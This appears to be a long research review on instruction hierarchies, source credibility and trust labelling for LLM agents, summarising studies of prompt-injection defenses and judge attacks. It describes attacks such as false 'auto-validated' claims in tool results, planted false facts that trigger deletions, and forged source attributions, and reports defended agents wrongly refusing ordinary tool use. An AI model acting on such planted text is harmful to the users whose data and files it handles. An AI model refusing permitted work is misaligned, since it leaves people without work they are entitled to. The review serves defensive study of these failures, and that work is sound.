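A larger problem is that people's authority usually depends on the subject. The firm's finance director can decide what salary an email offers but not which candidates to interview, and the head of recruiting can choose the candidates but not the salary, so neither should outrank the other on everything. *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes a participant's authority by the operations it may perform, the resources they apply to and any approvals they need, which a single number cannot record. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), some actions, such as payments, can require several parties to approve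 together, and permission to message an agent does not give the sender power to approve anything. A rank cannot express joint approval because it describes only one person's authority.

Rank doesn't determine access to information either. A senior engineer may outrank an HR assistant and still have no right to see salaries. *Harness-MU* (2026), a design for agents with several users, gives each user a ranked authority level but keeps a separate record of who may see each sensitive item. When Yang and colleagues tested whether models could enforce such permissions from the prompt, Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting restricted information fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. They recommend checking permissions outside the model and deriving authority from explicit, auditable policies, not from seniority alone.

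### Five fixed levels with reserved tokens

In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) instead built five levels into a model during training. From top to bottom, they are the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for an individual user, the user's message, and data or tool output. Each level has its own pair of reserved tokens, and every token also carries a role vector like the one Wu and colleagues proposed. Bolliger and Jäger trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,700 preference examples. Most of these were conflicts between levels, and they covered all ten pairs.

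Their loss is −log σ(m − δ), where m is the usual DPO margin between the right and wrong answers and δ is an extra margin that depends on the levels. If the levels run from 0 at the top to 4 at the bottom, and level i should win against level j, then

δ(i, j) = 0.3 · (j − i) · (4 − i)

When tool output conflicts with the platform's rules, the margin δ is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8. When it conflicts with the user's message, δ is 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3. Training therefore requires a much wider margin where a violation would be more serious. The distance between levels is meaningful here, unlike the gap between two privilege values.

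The trained model followed the higher level in 83.8% of conflicts, averaged over the ten pairs of levels. It refused 5.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 12.0% after training with ordinary DPO. It was right least often in conflicts between neighboring levels, at 71.9%, and most often in conflicts between the top and bottom levels, at 97.5%. Schemes with many levels may therefore be less reliable, because splitting one level into two creates a new pair of neighbors.

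Much of the model's success did not depend on the markers. When Bolliger and Jäger removed them and gave it the same conflicts as plain text, the trained model still chose correctly 79.3% of the time, only 4.5 points less than with the markers. The original Llama scored 66.0% on the plain text. Platform rules tend to have a recognizable style, so the trained model may partly have identified the levels by style, the same shortcut that undermines premise 4.

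Bolliger and Jäger also trained a version that merged the top three levels into one. With a simpler margin that depended only on distance, it followed the higher level in 77.8% of conflicts, compared with 71.9% for the five-level version. But it got only 51.1% right when the developer's prompt conflicted with a user's settings, which it had never learned to tell apart. It also refused harmless prompts about three times as often. These results come from one small model with one training run per version, and Bolliger and Jäger did not test adaptive attacks.

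### Few levels or many

A short list of levels is much easier to check. With k levels, k(k − 1)/2 pairs could conflict, so five levels give 10 pairs and 12 levels give 66. A developer can write training examples and tests for all 10 pairs, as Bolliger and Jäger did, and protect each level's markers with reserved tokens. If the harness chooses the values at run time, a developer cannot test every arrangement in advance, and the results with shifted numbers suggest that a model's behavior on one arrangement does not reliably predict its behavior on another.

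But a short list doesn't remove the differences between sources. When the partner and the guest share the user role, they still have unequal authority, and the assistant has to infer the difference from names, job titles or the order of the messages. An explicit value at least records what the firm decided, and its engineers can inspect it later.

Software can settle some of these conflicts before the model reads anything. If a folder contains an AGENTS.override.md file, Codex loads it instead of that folder's ordinary instruction file. Engineers have to know in advance which instructions replace which, so this doesn't work for the group chat, where someone first has to notice that emailing the candidate today conflicts with the partner's request for no contact this week.

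A few fixed roles are therefore too few for agents that serve several people or read instructions from many places, so this part of premise 5 fails for them. Privilege values are probably better used inside a role, as Zhang and colleagues intend. A model that confuses the partner's instruction with a recruiter's may send an email a week early, but one that confuses a stranger's page with either of them may send out the candidate database. The boundary between strangers' text and the firm's instructions should therefore not depend on comparing two numbers in a prompt.

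## Obeying a source and believing it

A ranking of sources, however many levels it has, determines only whose instructions the assistant should follow, not whose statements it should believe. Suppose the recruiter asks for an interview invitation for "Tuesday the 14th", and the calendar tool shows that the 14th is a Wednesday. The recruiter has the authority to request the invitation but is wrong about the date. The assistant should carry out the request without accepting the false date, probably by asking which day the recruiter means.

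Authority and credibility can therefore combine in four ways:

| | Believe its statements | Do not simply believe its statements |
|---|---|---|
| Follow its instructions | The firm's policy, in the developer message | The recruiter, who gives a false date |
| Do not follow its instructions | A calculator's output | An anonymous web page |

A single ranking can put the firm's policy at the top and the anonymous page at the bottom, but it can't order the recruiter and the calculator correctly for both instructions and facts. If the relevant kind of trust includes belief, premise 5 is false.

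The cells are only defaults. The firm's policy may give an outdated office address, and an anonymous page may give the correct start time for a conference.

### Steering an agent with a false claim

OpenAI's Model Spec gives tool output no authority, but that rule covers only instructions. Suppose the recruiter asks the assistant to invite the three strongest candidates who are still looking for work. Someone who wants one of them excluded posts on a public page that this candidate has just accepted another job. The assistant reads the page, drops the candidate and invites the next one on the list.

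The page contains no instruction, so ranking instructions doesn't help. An untrusted-data role doesn't help either, because the model is supposed to use text in that role as information. A model with the right training would ignore a line telling it to drop the candidate, but it could still act on the false news.

The damage can be much worse when an instruction depends on a condition. If a user tells an agent to delete the old files once the backup has finished, anyone who can plant a false report that it has finished can trigger the deletion. The user asked for the deletion, so strictly speaking this is not prompt injection, and a benchmark made up only of orders planted in web pages would miss it.

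### Untrusted answers in mock tool results

*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, by David Gros and Adam Gleave of the research organization FAR.AI, describes an experiment on AI judges which suggests that models can give a source little authority but too much credibility. Gros and Gleave expected an untrusted answer to be safest in the tool role, because that role has the lowest rank, but their results mostly showed the opposite.

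They compared five layouts of the same prompt. The first put everything in a single user message. The second moved the judge's instructions to the system message and left the answer in the user message. The third put the answer in the result of an invented tool call. The last two repeated the second and third with an added warning that the answer might be adversarial, and that the judge should ignore any instructions in it and "treat it strictly as text to evaluate".

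Three other models wrote the attacks, each in six runs. Each run refined one text against 20 questions, and Gros and Gleave then tried the best version on 60 new ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an attack succeeded if the judge marked the text as a correct answer even though it contained no solution. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of new questions on which the attack succeeded, averaged over the 18 runs.

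Gros and Gleave made three comparisons between layouts with and without the tool role for each of seven models on each of three tasks, or 63 in total. They excluded three for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it often wrote its scores in a format that their software could not read. Of the remaining 60, the ASR was higher with the tool role in 29, lower in one, and not clearly different in 30.

Many of these 29 comparisons share data, so they are not independent findings. The mathematics task accounts for 17 of the 29, and the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, for nine. But if the tool role gave useful protection, more than one comparison should have favored it.

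The results on the mathematics task, with the judge's instructions in the system message, were as follows:

| Model, ASR (%) | Answer in user message | Answer in tool result | User message, with warning | Tool result, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43 | 60 | 2 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75 | 97 | 65 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 91 | 36 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57 | 91 | 52 | 85 |
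| Gemma 4 26B | 26 | 53 | 34 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 52 | 80 | 36 | 68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91 | 100 | 81 | 99 |

For GPT-5.4, the warning nearly eliminated successful attacks when the answer was in the user message, but made no clear difference when it was in a tool result. With a warning, the attack success rate was 61 points higher for the tool result than for the user message, and the true gap is probably between 47 and 73. Without a warning, the gap was 17 points, which could be due to chance. Not all models overtrust tool results despite a warning, since the warning sharply reduced the attack success rate in the tool role too for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma.

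When the judge scored replies out of ten, the software originally took the first score in the judge's output. An attack could therefore succeed if the judge merely quoted the attacker's "10" before giving its own low score. Gros and Gleave repeated the search with software that took the last score instead. Most success rates fell, but the tool role now did clearly worse in 11 of 18 comparisons, up from five. For Sonnet 4.6, attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the user message and 21% of the time in the tool result.

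The experiment has several limits. The attackers refined their texts, but each final text had to work on every question, so Gros and Gleave call the attacks static. A candidate who tailors a false answer to one question might find a different layout easier to attack. All three tasks were grading tasks, so the results may not carry over to an agent that takes actions. The models also ran with their providers' default settings, under which most reported no extended reasoning.

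Medium reasoning closed the gap between the two roles for GPT-5.4 mini, with an ASR of 25% in the user message and 27% in the tool result. The warning now worked in both places, cutting the rates to 11% and 8%. But the attackers had developed these texts against the model without reasoning, and a new search against the model with reasoning might find more effective ones.

### Why a low-ranked role can be more convincing

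Gros and Gleave suggest that training teaches models to treat tools as a source of truth, because search results and program output are usually more reliable than the user's memory or the model's own. Many of the successful attacks falsely described the answer as "auto-validated" or something similar, which in a tool result looks like the output of a checking program. A model could ignore every instruction in a tool result and still believe such a claim.

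The results fit this explanation but do not establish it. Other successful attacks impersonated an authority and demanded a particular verdict, and the published rates combine these with the attacks that made false claims. So it isn't clear how much of the increase came from misplaced belief and how much from obedience.

The order of the text could also matter. In the user message for the mathematics task, an instruction to evaluate the answer comes after it. In the tool layout, the answer comes last, so nothing separates the attacker's text from the judge's verdict.

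Another possibility is that the judge misidentified who wrote the answer. In the user message, the words "Candidate response" come directly before the answer. In the tool layout, the answer is the whole result, so the judge might take "match confirmed" for a report from the tool. If so, the remedy would be to label the answer inside the result, for example with the separate fields for source and text that Anthropic recommends, rather than to change how much models trust tools in general.

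The invented tool call may itself have confused the models, since the prompt had told them not to use that tool. Most real agent sessions don't contain this kind of conflict. Gros and Gleave think results might improve if the answer arrived through a real coding agent's file-reading tools.

Role confusion is a weaker explanation. Ye and colleagues' probes showed that text marked as tool output still registers mostly as user text if it is written like a user's request. That could explain why the tool role gave no protection, but not why it often made attacks more successful.

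An experiment could separate most of these explanations by testing two sets of attacks, one containing only false claims and the other only orders. It would place each set in both roles, with the same label before the answer and the same closing line after it. If only the false claims worked better in the tool role, misplaced belief would be the likely cause.

### Splitting source from trust

The tool role currently marks both where a text came from and how far the model should trust it. But a calculator and a web browser are both tools, and their outputs don't warrant the same trust. One proposal is to use separate labels for the source (system, user or tool) and the level of trust (trusted or untrusted). A calculation would then be labeled "tool, trusted", a fetched page "tool, untrusted", and a page that the recruiter pastes into the chat "user, untrusted".

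Gros and Gleave suggest distinguishing "executable" from "non-executable" tool results instead. The to-do list in the recruiter's proposal would be executable, since the recruiter wants the assistant to act on it, and a candidate's answer in a grading task would not. This distinction would determine, case by case, whether the assistant should follow instructions in a tool result, but not how much it should believe the result's claims.

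A single trust label affects both whether an assistant believes a source and whether it obeys it. If a firm marks its payroll database as trusted so that the assistant will believe the salary figures, the assistant may also obey an instruction that an employee has typed into a comment field. Developers need separate settings for credibility and authority so that they can have the assistant believe a source without taking orders from it.

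The main objection is that cautious developers would mark everything as untrusted, which would make the label uninformative to the model. Almost any tool that reads outside text can return something hostile. People will blame a developer whose assistant leaks data, but few will notice an assistant that is slightly too wary.

Overuse would also change what the label means to the model. Suppose 95% of the text that developers mark as untrusted is accurate. A model that learns from such examples would learn that text with this label is usually right, and so would learn to believe it.

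*From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a document retrieval system that looks up each website in a dataset of trust scores and assigns a cautious default of 0.0 to any site not included. One of its filters keeps only documents with a score of at least 0.7. A candidate's personal site would almost certainly be missing from such a dataset, so the filter would exclude it just as it excludes a site with a long record of false stories.

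The objection is much stronger against a single trust label than against two settings. Giving all fetched text no authority does fairly little harm, because a user can still ask the assistant to follow a particular file. But giving it no credibility would ruin the assistant's answers, so developers have a reason to set credibility more carefully. A separate value for "unknown" would also help, so that a lack of information doesn't look like evidence of dishonesty.

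### What a truth value could mean

Suppose the firm's engineers can assign each source a truth value, and they give a candidate's personal site 0.6. The model needs a definition of what that number measures.

A trust level could be a rank, so that a source at 0.6 prevails over one at 0.5 whenever they disagree. This works when the payroll database contradicts the recruiter's memory of a salary, but it doesn't help when only one source mentions a fact. A rank also shares a flaw with privilege values, since a business directory at 0.6 would overrule six former colleagues at 0.59 on when a candidate left a company.

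The number could instead be a weight, meaning the amount of new evidence needed to change the belief. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, separate what a belief predicts from its weight in this sense. Suppose one list shows that 1 of 2 engineers replied to the firm's emails, and another shows that 20 of 40 did. Under a standard rule, the estimated chance of a reply after k replies to n emails is

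(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Both lists give an estimate of 0.5, but the second is based on much more evidence. One more reply would raise the first estimate to 3/5, or 0.6, but the second only to 22/43, or about 0.51.

Li and colleagues measured this weight in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model evidence about a biased coin, added new tosses and recorded how far its estimate moved. For an ideal observer, 64 earlier tosses should count as much as 64 new ones, whether the prompt lists them or only gives the totals. In the models, the 64 earlier tosses counted as much as 20 to 53 tosses when the prompt listed them, and 9 to 151 when it gave only totals. The largest models were no more accurate than the smallest.

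When a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the context, the same evidence was worth 58 to 67 tosses in either form. But the models' answers followed the written count even when it was wrong. So developers who want a truth value to act as a weight can't assume a model will apply it consistently, although working through the evidence explicitly seems to help.

### A probability of being right

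The clearest meaning for a truth value is the probability that the source is right. Take a yes-or-no claim, such as that a candidate would be willing to move to another city. Let p be the probability that the assistant gives the claim before it reads the source, and let r be the probability that the source is right. If the source asserts the claim, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(true | asserted) = p · r / (p · r + (1 − p) · (1 − r))

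Suppose the assistant starts at p = 0.3, because about three in ten similar candidates are willing to move. If the source is right 90% of the time, the new probability is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. The other cases work the same way:

| How often the source is right | Probability of the claim before | Probability of the claim after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.39 |
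| 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

How sure the assistant should be of a claim depends on how plausible the claim was to begin with as well as on the source's truth value, so a truth value of 0.9 does not always justify 90% confidence. A claim from a source that is right half the time should leave the probability unchanged. A source that is right only 10% of the time would lower the probability to about 0.05, because its assertion is evidence that the claim is false. On this scale, a default of 0.0 for unknown websites would mean that the model should believe the opposite of whatever they assert. To make the model ignore them, the developer would have to choose 0.5.

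The formula assumes that the source is equally accurate whether the claim is true or false, which is often untrue when people describe themselves. Suppose 90% of the firm's candidates speak fluent English, and every candidate claims to. These claims are right 90% of the time, but they carry no information, because the candidates who aren't fluent make the same claim. The probability that a candidate is fluent should stay at 0.90, but the formula with r = 0.9 would raise it to about 0.99.

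Using the formula repeatedly also assumes that the sources are independent. If ten independent sources, each right 60% of the time, all assert that the candidate would move, the probability rises from 0.30 to about 0.96. If nine of them copied the first, it should rise only to 0.39. An attacker can more easily put a claim on ten pages than get ten independent sources to assert it.

Reliability also varies by subject, so one number per source is too crude. The candidate's site might be right 98% of the time about the candidate's current employer and 60% of the time about who led a project. A payroll database may have accurate salaries but outdated job titles. A developer could assign a number to each kind of claim, but would have to know in advance which kinds will matter.

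An attacker can exploit any fixed truth value assigned to a source. A website may have a truth value of 0.95 after years of accurate articles, but that figure doesn't apply to a paragraph that someone inserts after breaking into the site. The attacker will choose an important claim to falsify.

### Whether models use a stated reliability

Even a well-chosen probability is useful only if the model responds to it correctly. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested this on small models by adding a hint to multiple-choice questions. The hint attributed one of four answers to a predictor and gave the predictor's accuracy, from 0% to 100%. They then compared how often the model chose that answer with and without the hint.

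With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time is only guessing, so its hint should have no effect. By Bayes' rule, a hint from a predictor with accuracy r should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 3r / (1 − r), if its mistakes fall equally on the other options. Raising the accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds by 361. In the experiment, the odds rose by a factor of about 4.3 for Qwen 3.5 2B and 1.5 for Gemma 4 E2B. Both models also moved toward the suggested answer when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 25%, and even when it gave it as 0%.

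Other descriptions of the source had similarly weak effects. Guo and colleagues attributed some hints to a professor, a friend or the user's dog, and the dog was about as persuasive as the friend. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the odds of the suggested answer by about half. Putting hints inside a mock retrieved document and explicitly warning the model not to trust it reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

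The models did interpret direct denials correctly, since they moved away from an answer when a professor's hint ruled it out. So the problem seems to be turning a statement about reliability into the right amount of belief.

Guo and colleagues also trained a small model on an artificial task to see how such a habit could arise. When they rewarded it equally for following hints from an informative source and an uninformative one, it began to follow the uninformative source too. This result makes it more plausible that training could teach a model to believe tool results too readily, but it doesn't show that this happened in any commercial model.

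The hint experiments covered only models with two to four billion parameters, and larger ones may do much better. But *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) had already reported the same general problem. In its experiments, which varied how informative and reliable the evidence was, models handled true evidence roughly as Bayesian theory requires but departed from the theory with other kinds.

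Models also prefer some sources to others, and a truth value would have to override those preferences. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, place or organization. They attributed each table to an invented source, presented every pair in both orders, and measured how the attribution changed the model's choice. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to individuals and social media users. They also preferred a table with any source to one without.

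These preferences are reasonable as defaults, but an attacker can exploit them by attributing a false claim to a civil registry. The invented agencies in the experiment had no track record, so the models were responding only to their names. Naming an impressive source could make text seem more credible, just as writing it like a user's request can make it seem to have more authority.

Repeating a less credible source's claim could be enough to make models prefer it to the claim from the better source. Schuster and colleagues used fine-tuning to reduce this bias by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. A model trained to discount repetition still has to recognize when several sources are independent.

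### Training models on source credibility

*Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to teach models to use credibility labels. The researchers marked each retrieved document as high, medium or low in credibility. They built about 15,000 training examples from existing collections of questions and dialogues. The collections had no ratings of truthfulness, so a search program labelled each text by its relevance to the question. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the correct answer, had it write an explanation that referred to the labels, and fine-tuned models to produce such explanations.

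They then tested whether this would carry over to labels based on age or truthfulness. In one test, the questions were about recent events, and most of the documents supplied were outdated or irrelevant. Another was a news quiz in which three-quarters of the articles were fake. The table shows how often versions of Llama-2-7B answered correctly.

| Version of Llama-2-7B, correct answers (%) | Recent events | Quiz with fake news |
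|---|---|---|
| No labels | 43.3 | 17.9 |
| Labels in the prompt, no training | 48.6 | 21.3 |
| Labels in the prompt, ordinary fine-tuning | 58.9 | 38.3 |
| Labels in the prompt, trained on labels | 82.6 | 44.2 |

Labels alone helped this model only slightly. Training on them helped a great deal with outdated documents, but most of the gain on the fake-news quiz came from ordinary fine-tuning. Of the two fine-tuned versions, one learned from explanations and the other only from answers, so the labels may not account for the whole difference between them.

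Pan and colleagues conclude that untrained models are not very sensitive to credibility labels. Their results for ChatGPT are less clear, since labels raised its score on the fake-news quiz from 23.1% to 40.8%. They also found that discarding low-credibility documents gave worse answers than keeping and labeling them, because some of those documents contained useful information. This is a good reason to use a credibility setting rather than a filter.

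The labels in these tests had weaknesses as a template for a message format. Pan and colleagues combined relevance, age and source reliability into a single label. They lowered a document's relevance level if it was too old, then took the lower of that level and the source's reliability, so "low" could mean that a document was false or merely old. In the fake-news quiz, every fake article also had low source reliability. The better a model learns to follow such labels, the more an attacker gains by getting a false document labeled "high".

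Models can also learn a source's reliability from its record, without being told what its label means. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that linked made-up names to famous people. Each statement started with one of two random strings of letters, used as tags. Statements with one tag agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and statements with the other contradicted them.

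The researchers then trained the model on new statements with the same two tags, but without questions that could show which statements were right. The model learned more from the statements with the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it was larger when the tag had more consistently indicated accuracy earlier in training.

This supports Gros and Gleave's explanation for the mock tool results. If a random string can gain credibility from its record in training, a tool marker probably can too, whatever rank the developer has given it. The evidence is indirect because Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied what a model stores in its weights during training, not how it uses a document in its prompt. Puzzlingly, in one test the model learned even more from statements with a completely new tag than from those with the reliable one.

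More recent retrieval systems usually attach scores when they fetch the documents. *AuthorityBench* (2026) describes methods that *AuthorityBench* groups as credibility-aware, in which developers assign the scores in advance or derive them from contradictions between sources. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) first combines a document's trust score τ with its relevance score s:

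r = α · τ + (1 − α) · s

The developer chooses α, which sets how much trust counts relative to relevance. With α = 0.5, a document with a trust score of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.4 gets a combined score of 0.65, and ranks above a document with a trust score of 0.3 and a relevance of 0.9, which gets 0.60. The system then gives the model the highest-ranked documents with their trust scores, and instructs it to rely more on documents with higher trust scores.

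Software uses the trust score to choose documents, so the score's effect on that choice is exact. Once the score is in the prompt, its effect depends on how much more the model relies on a document scored 0.9 than on one scored 0.6. The results with stated accuracy suggest that small models, at least, weigh such scores badly without special training.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also ranks documents by the reliability of their source, but the method did worse than ordinary retrieval on some queries. To fix this, the paper proposes adding a measure of how credible the content itself is. It leaves open how the method would perform if an attacker forged the source information to give misleading text a high score.

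For now, a few credibility levels are more realistic than a precise truth value. Developers could train a model on four levels (low, medium, high and unknown) and describe in words which subjects a source knows about. They would set authority separately, and anything from outside would have none by default. Even a correct label is not enough when a false claim could trigger an irreversible action. Before an agent deletes files because it read on a page that the backup has finished, the harness should check the backup directly.

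## Who decides which label a piece of text gets

Roles, privilege values and credibility levels protect a model only if the harness assigns them correctly. Premise 6 is that whoever builds the prompt can do this. Labeling a web page looks easy because the harness fetched the page and has its address, but it is harder to label text that people quote, forward and summarize.

### One email thread

Suppose the recruiter asks the assistant to summarize an email thread about an engineering job and save anything useful for later. The thread opens with a colleague's reply suggesting Thursday for the interviews. Below it, the colleague has quoted a message from a stranger who wants the shortlist of candidates.

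The recruiter's request is the easiest part to label. The recruiter logged in and typed it, so the harness can safely put it under the user role. This reasoning applies only to words the recruiter typed, because a chat window can detect a paste but not who wrote the pasted text.

The mail server can help check where the colleague's reply came from. Many organizations use DMARC, a standard for checking that an email came from the domain in its sender address. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, suggest that an agent could use such checks to decide which sender addresses to trust. But an email from a thief who had taken over the colleague's account would also pass the check. Even a genuine reply has only as much authority over the recruiter's assistant as the firm or the recruiter gives it.

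Only the colleague knows for certain where the stranger's message came from, because it arrived inside the colleague's email and the sender check covers that email as a whole. Mail programs usually set quotations apart with a symbol or a line, but the colleague could have edited the quotation. A stranger could also write an email that looks like a colleague's reply with a quotation below it. If the harness can't reliably separate the colleague's words from the quotation, it should label the whole body as untrusted. Little is lost here, since the assistant can still use the suggestion of Thursday as information.

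For the summary, the harness knows that the model wrote it and which texts the model had read, but not which text each sentence came from. Costa and colleagues apply a rule from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that tracks how data moves through a program. Text derived from several sources gets the most restrictive of their labels. If T means trusted, U means untrusted and ⊔ combines two labels, then

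T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

The summary is therefore untrusted, even if it mentions only the interviews on Thursday. Most formats would give it the assistant role, which doesn't show that it is untrusted.

Labels can also list who could have written a text and who may read it. Anyone who could have written any source of a derived text counts as a possible writer of that text, so the summary's possible writers are the recruiter, the colleague and the stranger. Only people who may read every source may read the derived text. If the recruiter, the colleague and a partner may read the thread, and the recruiter, the partner and the finance director may read a salary sheet, only the recruiter and the partner may read a summary of both.

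The rule is safe but crude, because one untrusted sentence affects the label of everything the model writes afterward. Costa and colleagues mention a less strict method, in which software identifies which messages influenced a reply and has the model rewrite it using only those messages. The new reply can have a less restrictive label.

The note saved to memory should keep the summary's label, but a plain text file has no place for one. When the assistant opens the file a week later, the note may look like the recruiter's own preference. In *Flowsh*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) solve this for agents that work through a command line. Their software stores each file's label in the file system, separately from its contents, so a new conversation that reads the note inherits its restrictions. More generally, *When Context Gets Root* warns that harnesses can lose track of where text came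 from when they rebuild a model's input.

### The circularity objection

*The Autonomy Tax*, from March 2026, calls premise 6 circular, because a developer who could recognize an attack well enough to put it under Meta-SecAlign's input role would have little need for the role. The paper also argues that a division into "user" and "input" is too simple for agents, which read user commands, database results, scraped pages and uploaded files. It adds that an attacker could write text meant to influence whatever assigns the roles, for example by asking for the user role.

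In one of two experiments with the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, the researchers ran 97 AgentDojo tasks with every tool result placed under the input role. The model completed 89.7% of them, compared with 86.6% for an undefended Llama-3-8B. A scanner found attack-like phrases in the tool results of 24.7% of the tasks, but the model never refused or warned about them. The researchers concluded that the input role does not make an agent more defensive.

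The experiment does not support that conclusion. Meta-SecAlign's training rewards answering as if the injection were absent, so a successful defense would also produce no warnings. The researchers counted completed tasks and warnings, but not how often the model obeyed an injected instruction.

The other experiment used 1,000 single prompts, half of them adversarial. With each prompt under the user role, the model refused 68.0% of the adversarial ones. The researchers then moved the prompts to the input role and added a user message asking the model to process the request that followed. Refusals of adversarial prompts rose to 79.6%, the same rate as the undefended Llama-3.1-8B, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.2% to 3.6%.

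This experiment is also a poor test of an untrusted-data role, because the added user message asked the model to act on the text under input. The scoring counted every reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, so a model that only described the text would have failed. The results by type of attack are more informative. Even with the input role, 53.4% of direct requests succeeded, compared with 2.8% of attempts to remove the model's restrictions. This suggests the model was responding partly to familiar wording, as one would fear given premise 4.

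### What defense training did to agents

*The Autonomy Tax* also measured how defense training affects an agent's ordinary work. The researchers gave each agent up to ten steps per AgentDojo task and added an attack-like phrase to about 30% of the tool results. They checked the first action separately because the agent takes it before reading any tool output.

| Model and training | Valid first action (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
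|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 96.9 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 22.7 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 52.6 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 94.8 | 85.6 |
| Mistral-7B, undefended | 97.9 | 50.5 |
| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 23.7 | 14.4 |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 53.6 | 1.0 |

The StruQ models mostly failed by producing actions that the harness could not read, while the SecAlign models refused to use their tools. Asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, the Llama model with SecAlign replied that it could not access files, although the system prompt gave it tools to do so. The harness treated such refusals as errors and retried, often getting the same answer until the steps ran out. Mistral ran out of steps on 99% of tasks with SecAlign, compared with 49.5% without it.

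Llama with StruQ produced a valid first action less than a quarter of the time but still completed four-fifths of the tasks, so retries must often have worked. SecAlign's refusals may also come from the version of the training that the researchers describe. In their example, the preferred answer refuses to follow instructions from a file and warns about them, whereas in the original SecAlign, the preferred answer does what the user asked.

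The paper's security results look even worse, partly because of how the researchers chose the prompts. They picked 160 of the 289 adversarial prompts because undefended models refused them and defended models complied, and they defined the harmless category as technical texts that an undefended model would accept and a defended one would refuse. Llama-3-8B refused 82.7% of the adversarial prompts without a defense, 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. It refused none of the harmless texts without a defense, 70.5% with StruQ and 24.6% with SecAlign. These figures illustrate kinds of failure, as the paper acknowledges, but don't show how common they are.

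The agent results are still a serious reason for concern about StruQ and SecAlign, and they fit the sharp fall in completed tasks that Chen and colleagues found when they applied SecAlign to a larger model. But Meta-SecAlign, the only one of the three defenses with a separate input role, was nearly as useful as an undefended model, so the results are not evidence against an untrusted-data role in itself.

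### Labels that follow the source

Text can be untrusted without being hostile, but the circularity objection equates the two. *SecPO* separates them by assuming that the harness labels each input for the agent as trusted or untrusted according to its source. A developer can put every public web page under the input role without judging whether any of them contains an attack. The agent experiment in *The Autonomy Tax* put tool results under that role in the same way, and the model completed about as many tasks as before.

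Labeling by source also keeps attackers from getting a more trusted role by asking for one, because ordinary code can assign the role from the page's address without using the page's text. Such requests could still work if a harness uses a language model to read the text and choose a role.

This settles the most common cases, such as a page from the open web, a candidate's attachment or an email from an unknown address. It doesn't settle the email thread, because the colleague's reply fits two of *SecPO*'s examples: an email from someone the user knows, which it lists as trusted, and a copied paragraph, which it lists as untrusted.

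A source can also have many authors. The firm's internal wiki may be trustworthy in general, but if every contractor can edit it, a page's address doesn't show who wrote a given line. A support database belongs to the firm but contains text from thousands of customers. A useful label for such a source describes who can write to it rather than who owns it, so the firm's engineers have to find out who can write to each field.

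*SecPO* explicitly excludes cases where the agent must work out the trust label itself, and cases where the model should follow instructions in the data because they fit the user's request. A correct label therefore does not determine what the model should do with the to-dos in the recruiter's proposal.

### Making the safe label the default

Developers often know where text came from when their code receives it, but lose that information a few lines later. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave point out that developers commonly insert untrusted text straight into a prompt template and have no standard way to mark it off. They call for new ways to represent untrusted input.

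An API could provide typed content fields, like the untrusted-text block in OpenAI's Model Spec. The default for unmarked text determines what happens when a developer forgets a label. If unmarked text counts as trusted, a stranger's text gains authority, and nobody may notice until an attack. With an untrusted default, the assistant ignores a legitimate instruction, which the developer will probably discover the first time someone tests it.

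#### Template strings in Python

Python, the main language for AI software, added template strings, or t-strings, in version 3.14, and they could supply such labels automatically. *PEP 750* (Baker, van Rossum and colleagues, 2024) proposed the feature. Developers often build prompts with f-strings, which insert values into a sentence and return ordinary text. Once the harness has inserted a web page this way, no later step can distinguish the page from the developer's words.

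A t-string looks almost the same in code:

`t"Summarize this page: {page}"`

Pozo Ramos explains in *Python 3.14 Preview* that a template string returns a Template object instead of finished text, so a program can inspect and change the inserted values before assembling them. A prompt library could use this to put "Summarize this page:" in a trusted block and the page in an untrusted one, without extra work from the developer. The programming podcast Talk Python mentions prompts for language models as one possible use.

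The protection depends on using t-strings throughout. In the forum thread *Concerned about Virality of T-Strings (PEP 750)*, a developer using a beta of Python 3.14 described splitting a database query over three lines and typing "f" instead of "t" before the last one. Python merged the user's value into the fixed part of the template, where the library would treat it as trusted.

A t-string also records that the program inserted a value, but not who wrote it. The recruiter's question and the stranger's page may both be inserted values. To distinguish them, the functions that fetch pages and receive chat messages would have to label the text they return.

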